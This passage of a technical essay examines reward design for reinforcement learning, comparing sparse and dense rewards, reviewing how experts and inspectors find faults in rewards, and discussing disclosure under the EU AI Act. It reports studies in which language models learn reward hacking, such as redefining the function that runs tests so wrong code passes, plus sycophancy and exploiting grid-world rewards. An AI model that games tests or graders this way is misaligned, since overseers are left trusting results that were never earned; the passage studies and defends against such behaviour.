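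Shaped rewards also tend to fail more visibly than sparse ones. A boat that burns while circling a lagoon makes a memorable video, but when a sparse reward teaches an agent nothing, the researcher usually tries another reward and the failure is left out of lists of failures. Designers are also more likely to add shaping to tasks where a sparse reward has already failed, so shaped rewards may be used on harder tasks.

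A fair comparison needs the same model and the same tasks, with only the reward changed. A few experiments in 2026 did this with language models. Most measured how well the models learned, and only one directly compared how often they cheated.

### Full marks or partial marks for code

Wong and colleagues make that comparison in an appendix to their paper. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard programming problems. The environment had a deliberate loophole that let a model redefine the function that ran the tests, so that wrong code would pass. They trained with GRPO for 400 steps and ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

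A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and up to 3 for passing the tests. In the sparse version, it earned the 3 points only if it passed every test. In the dense version, it earned them in proportion to the number of tests it passed, so passing six out of ten would earn 1.8 points.

Hacking took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, hacking was about as common under both rewards, and performance was only slightly better with the dense one. These results support neither expectation about which kind of reward is safer.

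The models first exploited the loophole about equally early under both rewards. Hacking was then slower to take over under the dense reward, because the first 50 hacks received a smaller average advantage. For example, suppose one of 16 answers to a problem is a hack, none of the honest answers passes every test, and full marks count as 1 for simplicity.

| Reward | Scores of the 15 honest answers | Score of the hack | Advantage of the hack |
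|---|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | all 0 | 1 | +3.87 |
| Partial marks | five at 0, five at 0.4, five at 0.8 | 1 | +1.62 |

Partial marks raise the group's average and spread out its scores, so an answer with full marks stands out less. This applies both to a hack and to the first honest answer that passes every test, since they earn the same score. Partial marks can therefore slow the spread of cheating without giving honest work a higher reward than cheating.

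The dense reward in this experiment counted the same tests as the sparse reward and did not favor any particular way of writing the program, so it could not introduce a mistake like the bicycle's. In this experiment, partial marks neither closed an existing loophole nor made it much worse. Rewards for intermediate steps could behave differently. With ten runs per experiment, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

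Two runs with the dense reward failed in another way, with the model's answers suddenly becoming so long that every one hit the length limit. One of these runs used a version of the environment without the loophole, so the failure didn't depend on cheating. Runs with the standard pass/fail reward didn't fail this way.

Wong and colleagues think the main cause was how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On an easy problem, where answers pass 90% of the tests on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, an answer that passes 70% has an advantage of −2. On a hard problem, where the average is 10% and the standard deviation is 20 points, an answer that passes no tests has an advantage of only −0.5. Training then discourages the partly correct answer more than the one that passes nothing. GRPO's tendency to penalise long wrong answers less than short ones may have contributed, but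 the researchers considered this a smaller factor because the pass/fail runs didn't collapse.

### Partial credit on one mathematics problem

A study published in August 2026 found a much larger difference, though in learning and not in cheating. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy this equation:

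12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so one of the two brackets must be zero. The first case has 67 solutions and the second has 51. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the pair that appears in both cases. The rewards for the milestones were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer received 1 regardless of the steps, and 118, the result of forgetting to subtract the shared pair, received 0.6.

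The researchers also made two altered versions of the model, one fine-tuned to produce the right answer more often and one fine-tuned to avoid it. They then estimated how often each version reached 117, using 128 attempts:

| Version of the model | Before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
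| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model mostly failed without the dense reward and succeeded with it. The dense reward hardly mattered for the version that already reached the answer about a quarter of the time, as the last two columns differ by one attempt in 128. This fits the earlier point that a sparse reward works when a model succeeds often enough by chance.

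The version that never reached the answer still learned something from the dense reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward a solution earns for all five milestones or for answering 118. Clay and colleagues treat this as evidence of partial learning. But a rising dense reward can also mislead an overseer, who would see steady improvement in a model that never got the answer right.

The dense reward needed safeguards. Clay and colleagues note that models often repeat early steps to collect more partial credit, so they subtracted 0.3 from solutions that went in circles without reaching the right answer. They also subtracted 0.5 from solutions that didn't put the final answer in a box. They made later milestones worth more because a model might stop partway if all milestones earned the same reward. The first three milestones earn a total of 0.20, compared with 0.45 if each were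 worth 0.15.

Someone could write such a reward only if they already knew both the solution and the most likely wrong answer. The researchers call the set-up idealised. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show that it became better at mathematics generally. The result does show that a sparse reward can fail where an accurate dense one succeeds, which matters when comparing failure rates if failing to learn counts as going wrong.

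### When a near miss earns almost full marks

In a second task, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce an exact quotation, the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. The sparse reward required the whole line and deducted something for extra text. The dense reward used edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the target:

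reward = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The target had 68 characters and spelled "you're" without its apostrophe. A model that included the apostrophe would be one edit away and would score 1 − 1/69, or about 0.986. Removing the apostrophe would add only 0.014 to that score, but under the sparse reward it would raise the score from 0 to at least 0.5.

The dense reward led to fewer exact matches than the sparse one in the model that the researchers had already fine-tuned towards the quotation. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to be exact. This resembles the trade-off between speed and accuracy that Patel and colleagues found with more lenient rewards.

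The result was different for models that hadn't had this preparation:

| Unmodified model | Exact matches before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two smallest models did better with the edit-distance reward, though neither model reliably produced the exact line. Qwen2-7B did well with either reward. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the line before training and didn't learn it with either reward. The starting chance of success therefore mattered more than size, and the edit-distance reward couldn't always make up for a starting chance of zero.

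### Dense rewards in larger systems

Experiments on more practical tasks have also had mixed results. *FLARE* (2026) trained two versions of a coding agent to fix problems in software projects. One earned a reward only if the final result passed, while the other also earned rewards for its steps, which a language model scored. Both had the same starting model, data and training budget. The pass/fail version solved an average of 37.8% of tasks across four benchmarks. The version with step rewards did better on all four, by 2.8 percentage points on one of them.

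*ACE-SQL* (2026) found the opposite in a system that turns questions into database queries. A retriever chooses the relevant database columns, and a generator writes the query. The sparse reward gave the retriever credit only for choosing exactly the right columns. The dense reward gave partial credit for covering the right columns and avoiding irrelevant ones. The retriever improved by 2.7 points with the sparse reward and by 0.8 with the dense one. With the dense reward, the whole system ended up 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning.

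*ACE-SQL* suggests two explanations. One is that partial credit favours choices that look reasonable but are incomplete. If a query needs four columns, a retriever that finds three and nothing irrelevant would score well, but the generator couldn't write a correct query from those three. The other is that the retriever's dense reward produced larger and more frequent updates than the generator's sparse one, so it dominated the training of the whole system. This second explanation resembles OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which added reward signals weakened the main one.

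These two experiments measured the systems' performance and didn't count hacks. *FLARE* based partial credit on a model's judgement of whole steps and kept the final test, while *ACE-SQL* used a formula that could rate an unusable choice highly. How well partial credit tracks success may matter more than how often the system receives it.

### Model size and the choice of reward

Most of the models in these comparisons had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers can train small models many times and change one part of the reward at a time, which helps them find out how a failure develops, but the results are weaker evidence of how often the largest models fail.

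*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested a wider range of model sizes on simple grid worlds. One was a version of the boat race, in which an agent is meant to follow arrows around a track. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, began stepping on and off one arrow tile to collect its reward repeatedly. The researchers hadn't told it to complete laps, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the intended route from the grid alone. It also earned more of the visible reward, averaging 24.07 against GPT-5-mini's 9.43.

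The researchers then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible rewards in several grid worlds. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Finer credit assignment, which credits individual steps more precisely, didn't solve the problem because it still taught the models to pursue the wrong reward. Larger models within this range didn't solve it either.

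Larger models could change the comparison in either direction. A more capable model succeeds by chance more often, so it needs less guidance, which shrinks the main disadvantage of a sparse reward. But *Specification Gaming* points out that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small error that a weaker one would miss. That applies to a test suite as much as to a shaping bonus, and Rajan's stronger attacker got more wrong patches past the same tests. Even if a 4-billion-parameter model cheats equally often under two rewards, a much larger one may still find a loophole in only one of them.

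## Whether inspectors can find faults in a reward

A loophole in a reward does no harm if someone finds and closes it before training starts. The case for legible rewards depends on people being able to do this. Experts often make mistakes when they write rewards, even for very small tasks, and a reader of the reward could easily make the most common mistake too.

### Thirty experts and one small task

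For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function. Of these, 92% had used trial and error, meaning writing a reward, training an agent on it and changing the reward if the result is disappointing. The researchers then watched 30 experts, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward for a simple task.

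The task takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and when it does, it has to go back to the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The experts had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

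All the available algorithms could have learned from the task reward, which was 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the experts added shaping. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task, because its optimal policy left the agent hungry more often than necessary in at least one layout. Many of these faults depended on the layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, but only 47% were correct with the two as far apart as possible. An expert who tested a reward on an easy layout might have seen nothing wrong.

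Many experts also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or group of settings at the expense of others. The researchers checked 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in the easy layouts. They trained new agents on all of these experts' rewards, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward scored 138,092 over all of training and the chosen one scored 1,031.

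In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the same task with Q-learning. They ranked the rewards by how well agents did during training, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An inspector therefore can't tell from a reward's text how quickly an agent will learn from it, because that depends on the learner. The researchers recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn.

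### Judging each step instead of the total

The main cause of the incorrect rewards was that experts misunderstood how a learning algorithm uses them. Most experts (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good condition that lasts can be worth more than a very good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of the experts said anything suggesting they had considered this.

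One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The expert chose these rewards:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. For a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the worst layout of the smaller grid. The agent earns 0.3 on each step to the food, or 2.7 in all, if it doesn't become thirsty on the way. It then eats for about ten steps and earns 10. When it becomes thirsty, it walks back, earning −0.35 on the first step and −1 on each of the other eight, or −8.35 in all. The round trip earns 4.35 in 28 steps, or about 0.16 per step, while staying at the water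 earns 0.3 on every step when the agent isn't thirsty.

A reviewer who read the table one row at a time would probably approve it, since each number is reasonable for its condition. The fault appears only when someone works out what the agent could earn over a whole episode.

The study is limited evidence about inspection. The experts were writing rewards under time pressure, and a reviewer with a day to study a finished reward might do better. They also worked on only one task. But that task was far smaller than most real ones, and the reward had only four numbers.

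### Eight checks for a written reward

Some of the same researchers had already proposed a more systematic way to review a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave, with no guarantee that they preserve the task |
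| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks differently from almost everyone |
| Risk tolerance | A willingness to gamble that people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Changes made to the reward because an agent learned badly |
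| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends an episode |

The researchers applied these checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They examined ten closely and usually had to write to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

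Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes or a bonus for overtaking. Such terms can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also penalizes moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The researchers examined ten of the papers closely, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping from its task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. A reader of the other six would have had to work out which terms stated the aim and which were hints.

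A reward term can be wrong even when it looks like part of the aim. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A car that always stops halfway would earn 0.5 on average, the same as one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second car, because it would never leave them stranded partway.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

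The check on preference order needs only two outcomes whose ranking people agree on. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car, then estimated each outcome's undiscounted return.

The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 0.00002 for collision damage, up to 2 for overlapping the pavement and up to 2 for overlapping the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long, and the car reaches 60 km/h, then crashes in the opposite lane at the halfway point:

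500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The parked car earns 0, so the reward ranks the crash far above staying parked. By crashing, the car misses out on the 500 points for the rest of the route, so a car that could drive safely would still earn more by finishing. But a car that always crashed halfway would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

Nine of the ten closely examined papers allowed this comparison, and seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash higher. The table shows five of the nine:

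| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

These returns depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the researchers expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. The test takes a few lines of arithmetic, requires no training, and would have exposed a serious fault in most of these published rewards. It works because the reviewer adds up the rewards for a whole trip, which most of Booth and colleagues' experts did not do.

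### How much risk a reward accepts

The last two rewards in the table rank the outcomes correctly, but they may still tolerate too many crashes. To test this, a reviewer finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

For the intersection task, this gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about five trips for each crash and makes half a trip before crashing. Each trip is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to a crash every 0.11 km.

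Even under the crowd-driving reward, the most cautious of the nine, a crash every 1.02 km is acceptable. Knox and colleagues compared this rate with American accident statistics and estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable under this reward.

The test also shows how large a crash penalty would have to be. Suppose the CARLA reward should favour driving only if the car crashes less than once in 2,000 km, roughly the estimated rate for those drunk teenagers. With a 1 km route and 1,003 points for each successful trip, a crash would need a return of about −2 million, a number few designers would reach by intuition.

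A penalty that large could make the task much harder to learn. An untrained car crashes constantly, so it might learn never to move. The researchers acknowledge this objection and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer could put the correct penalty in the task reward and add temporary shaping that offsets part of it early in training, then fades as the car improves. A reviewer could then check the task reward for acceptable risk separately from the shaping.

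Another suggestion is to express every term in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights for unlike things. Governments already do this for some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million.

### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

The crash test works only if a person can add up the reward. If the reward is a long list of numbers or a neural network, an inspector might first look for a simpler reward that favours the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave do this by reversing potential-based shaping. Their program searches for a potential whose shaping term, when added to the reward, makes it as simple as possible. The simpler reward has the same optimal policies as the original because potential-based shaping doesn't change them.

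The corridor with the perfect potential shows how this works. Shaping the reward again with the negatives of the original potentials (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3, and 0 at the goal) restores the task reward:

| Move | Shaped reward | Second shaping term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 to goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | −0.19 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.19 | 0 |
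| 2 to 1 | −0.171 | 0.9 × (−0.81) + 0.9 = 0.171 | 0 |

An inspector who doesn't know the original potential needs a measure of simplicity to find it. Counting the non-zero rewards would work here, because the task reward has one and the shaped reward has four. But a count can't guide a search that improves the potential in small steps, so Jenner and Gleave used substitutes, such as the average size of the rewards. With that substitute, the program would not choose the task reward in the corridor, because the sizes of the eight rewards add up to 1 for the task reward and about 0.59 for the shaped one. This is a good reason to follow their advice to compute several simplified versions.

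The method worked well on their ten-by-ten grids, where it recovered something close to the original reward even after random shaping. It worked less well on rewards that a system had learned from demonstrations or comparisons between behaviours. On the grids, these rewards remained noisy and hard to understand after simplification. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards contained real errors, since the method could have removed shaping alone. An inspector could therefore treat such a failure as evidence of errors, but would still not know what the errors are.

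They also point out that equivalent rewards may differ in how easy they are to learn from, so the simplified version can mislead an inspector about a training run that stops early.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If an inspector has a trusted reward to compare with, a program can measure how far another reward is from it. In 2021 Gleave and four co-authors introduced a measure called EPIC, which ignores potential-based shaping and changes of scale. Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from state s to a random state by a random action, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. EPIC first adjusts the reward for every move from s to s′:

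adjusted reward = R + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, but it also changes the averages, and the changes cancel exactly. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

A small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the corridor, for example, a bonus above about 0.27 for each step right keeps the agent from the goal. With equal weight on all eight possible moves, the distances are:

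| Rewards compared | EPIC distance | Does the agent reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, and the same reward with any potential-based shaping | 0 | Under both |
| Task reward, and a bonus of 0.25 | 0.15 | Under both |
| A bonus of 0.25, and a bonus of 0.3 | 0.02 | Only with 0.25 |

The last pair is much closer than the pair above it, but only the last pair differs in outcome. EPIC gives little warning about unsafe shaping, though it handles the kind that was already safe.

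*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that correcting one bias in a reward model used to train language models may help or harm the policy that trains on it. The proof uses four cases with the same rewards and test data but different starting policies. Any distance computed on the test data is the same in all four, but the correction's effect on performance ranges from positive to negative. An inspector who examines only the reward and a fixed set of examples can't tell these cases apart.

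To find faults in a reward, EPIC also needs a trusted reward to compare it with. Jenner and Gleave note that people usually learn a reward from feedback because they don't have a correct one. Without a trusted reward, EPIC can still show which learned rewards are similar, but not whether any of them is correct.

### Inspecting a reward that a network has learned

An inspector with no trusted reward for comparison can test a learned one by checking how its score would change if the behaviour were different. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automated this test in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Suppose a reward gives a car 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane from the same starting position. A person who sees both paths and both scores can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

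The method looks for pairs of paths that a viewer is likely to learn from. It favours pairs that start from the same important moment, look alike and receive very different scores. The researchers tested it on a learned reward for a simulated rescue from a burning building. They used a second neural network in place of human viewers, training it on 800 pairs and having it predict the scores of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real scores, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. A person might learn more from each pair than the network did, but would be unlikely to study 800 of them.

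Other researchers look for particular biases in language-model rewards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy. It also identified two new biases, a sensitivity to the position of an answer and a preference for the writing styles of certain models. A simple correction inside the reward model could reduce the biases for length, overconfidence and position, but those for sycophancy and writing style were harder to correct. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether a reward model's judgements remain reliable when someone alters the prompt or the answer. Changing an answer's style caused larger and more frequent problems than changing the prompt. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, then uses the explanations to find biases and create training data to correct them.

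An inspector who tests for known biases can miss new ones. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) had one language model, the Hacker, search for answers that a reward model overrated. A small network, the Auditor, learned to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity, while the Hacker learned to avoid detection.

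The researchers then tested the Auditor on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model's average scores were almost identical, at 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor separated the two groups best, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained evidence of the exploits that its final score did not reflect.

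In the second stage, the researchers trained a new model and multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's score. With a power of 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to about 0.71 if the Auditor's score is 0.89, and to 0.04 if it is 0.21. The results for one 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Behaviour | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
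| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |

The Auditor almost eliminated the increases in sycophancy and length, but the model still cheated on coding tasks nearly five times as often as before training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length did little better than chance at detecting coding exploits. Beigi and colleagues add that the method needs access to the reward model's internal activity and may miss faults that come from the human preferences. If the people who compared answers consistently preferred flattery, the Auditor could treat flattery as quality.

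The Auditor is also a neural network that nobody can read. It can flag an answer that looks like an exploit, but the overseer still has to find out what the reward model got wrong. Developers often start from the model's outputs instead, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins and engineers did when they audited coding environments.

### What people understand when they see a reward

Studies confirm that people often cannot judge a reward function from seeing it alone. When participants in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than chance at picking the one that would produce the better policy. The paper also tested a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matched a person's own, which turns the crash-or-park comparison into a number. Most participants chose better with this score, and 73% liked it best when they could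 also see the behaviours. One said the pictures showed which behaviours the reward favoured.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that the more features a reward had, the less well people understood it and the harder they had to work. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Simplified summaries were the next best approach, and they reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

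A summary saves effort by leaving out differences, so someone has to decide which ones are unimportant. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* describes a mathematical method that groups similar situations and balances the detail it keeps against the error in the rewards a reader would predict. But a small error in a reward can hide a large difference in behaviour. A summary that rounded the corridor's bonus to one decimal place would show both 0.26 and 0.28 as 0.3, though the agent reaches the goal with 0.26 but not with 0.28.

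In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's behaviour. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing how much reward of each type, such as reward for damaging an enemy fort, the agent expected from each action. A second group saw maps of what the agent was focusing on, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

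Participants who saw both kinds of explanation were significantly better at describing how the agent made decisions than those who saw neither. But no group improved steadily at predicting the agent's next move over 14 decisions. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some of those with both said they had struggled to take everything into account.

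The agent also had a fault. It had learned its estimates while sometimes acting at random, so they included penalties for accidentally attacking its own side, although it no longer acted at random after training. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed that the agent expected penalties without reason, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars therefore seem to have helped people find the fault, but most people who saw the bars still missed it.

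### What developers have to disclose

Outside inspectors can apply these tests only if the developer discloses the reward. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XI, include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

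Providers must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Companies that build products on a model receive a different set of information, and the Act's list of what they must receive doesn't include what the model optimises for. The public summary the Act requires covers the content used for training but not the rewards. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

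The wording of Annex XI allows very general answers. The CARLA reward's designers could have truthfully written that their system optimised for progress, speed and the avoidance of collisions, without revealing that the penalty for wrecking the car was 0.00002 points. To compare a crash with staying parked, an authority would need the weights and the rules for ending an episode. For a language model, it would need the graders, the weight on each reward signal and any changes during training. Annex XI doesn't list these items separately, although the European Commission can ask a provider for more information when assessing compliance.

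Much of what the public knows comes from documents that developers choose to publish. A system card, released with a new model, mainly covers safety tests. It can reveal that a model cheats, but a general description of training doesn't show whether the reward encouraged the cheating. Some technical reports give more detail. Xiaomi's 2026 report describes how the company combined test results with two quality scores for some coding tasks, and how often it detected reward hacking. OpenAI's account of the goblins identified the reward that had favoured them, but the company published it after removing that reward from training, so outsiders had no chance to find the fault first.

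## Whether the guidance has to be in the reward at all

The conflict between learnability and legibility is fundamental only if the information that speeds learning has to pass through the reward. Wiewiora's result on starting estimates shows that it doesn't have to for learners that keep a table of values. Designers of larger systems can use a better starting policy, easier practice problems, exploration, advice about actions, or a teacher model that scores every word. These methods leave the task reward unchanged, but they give an overseer something else to inspect, because a developer could publish a short, correct reward and still have guided the system heavily by other means.

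### A better starting policy

With a sparse reward, a lot depends on how often a model succeeds before training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each of 16 attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a success among 16 attempts | Average number of groups until the first success |
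|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ (guessing at the 20-choice lock) | 0.0015% | 65,500 |

Pretraining moves a model up this table by making each correct step somewhat more likely, even if the model has never seen the solution. An agent that got each of the lock's 20 choices right 80% of the time, instead of 50%, would open it on about 1.2% of attempts (0.8²⁰). Because these modest gains multiply over a long answer, a pretrained model can learn from a reward that a learner starting from nothing could not learn from.

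The wait also shows up in training. In the quotation task, the model that Clay and colleagues started at 3.5% made little progress for about 40 steps, then learned the line almost perfectly.

If pretraining isn't enough, designers can add demonstrations for the system to imitate. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes two drawbacks. The system practises only in situations the demonstrator gets into, so after an early mistake it faces situations it hasn't practised. It may also copy the demonstrator's style and confidence without the accuracy.

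An overseer then has to understand the starting model as well as the reward. Clay and colleagues trained two models on mathematics prompts with random rewards between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, because training reinforced answers it already tended to give and many of those were right. But a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a mathematics benchmark. The reward contained no information in either case, so nobody could have predicted these results from the reward alone.

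### Easier problems

A designer can also raise the success rate by changing the problems. Suppose the agent at the lock first practises on a lock that needs only the first correct choice, then on one that needs the first two, and so on up to 20. At each stage it has one new choice to learn, which takes 1.5 attempts on average, so it opens the full lock after about 30 attempts. The reward is still 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise, but the solution is now in the curriculum, the sequence of practice tasks. The designer needed the combination to build the practice locks, and anyone who compared them could work it out.

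Most curricula contain much less of the solution than this, and easier problems may also make a model less likely to learn to cheat. Wong and colleagues tested them in the coding environment where a model could redefine the function that ran its tests. They replaced some hard problems with easier ones, keeping the datasets the same size, which raised the model's success rate before training from 20% to 38% in one dataset and 49% in another. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard dataset but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average, and after training the model scored about 4 percentage points higher on a common set of test problems.

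Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers compete with cheating for reinforcement. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is a hack that scores the same as a correct answer. If 3 of the others are correct, the hack's advantage is +1.73. If 7 are correct, its advantage falls to +1.00, and training reinforces 7 correct answers, rather than 3, for every hack.

Easier problems might only have delayed the cheating, so the researchers extended the runs on the easiest dataset from 400 to 800 steps. Performance and the rate of cheating changed little. The evidence comes from only one small model and ten runs per dataset, and the experiment mixed easier problems in rather than putting them first. In a separate biography-writing task, easier prompts made one type of monitor slightly less effective against invented facts.

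A person can read a set of practice problems more easily than they can read a neural network, but they may not notice what the problems have in common, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun.

### Exploration bonuses and advice about actions

In one common kind of exploration bonus, the nth visit to a state earns b/√n, so with b = 1 the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the solution, which is an advantage over most shaping, but the bonus is still part of the reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues classify such bonuses under exploration, separately from reward design, while Bahrpeyma treats them as shaping that changes over time. Bahrpeyma's classification is more useful to an overseer because two agents with different histories can get different rewards for the same move, so no fixed table can list the rewards.

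Designers can encourage exploration without changing the reward by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely choices more common. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. This adds almost nothing for an overseer to read, but it doesn't indicate which unlikely choices are worth trying.

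Advice about actions, as in the PIES method described earlier, does give hints. Another method, *CADENT* (2026), nudges a student's policy towards a teacher's by an amount proportional to the difference between them:

nudge = λ × (teacher's probability − student's probability)

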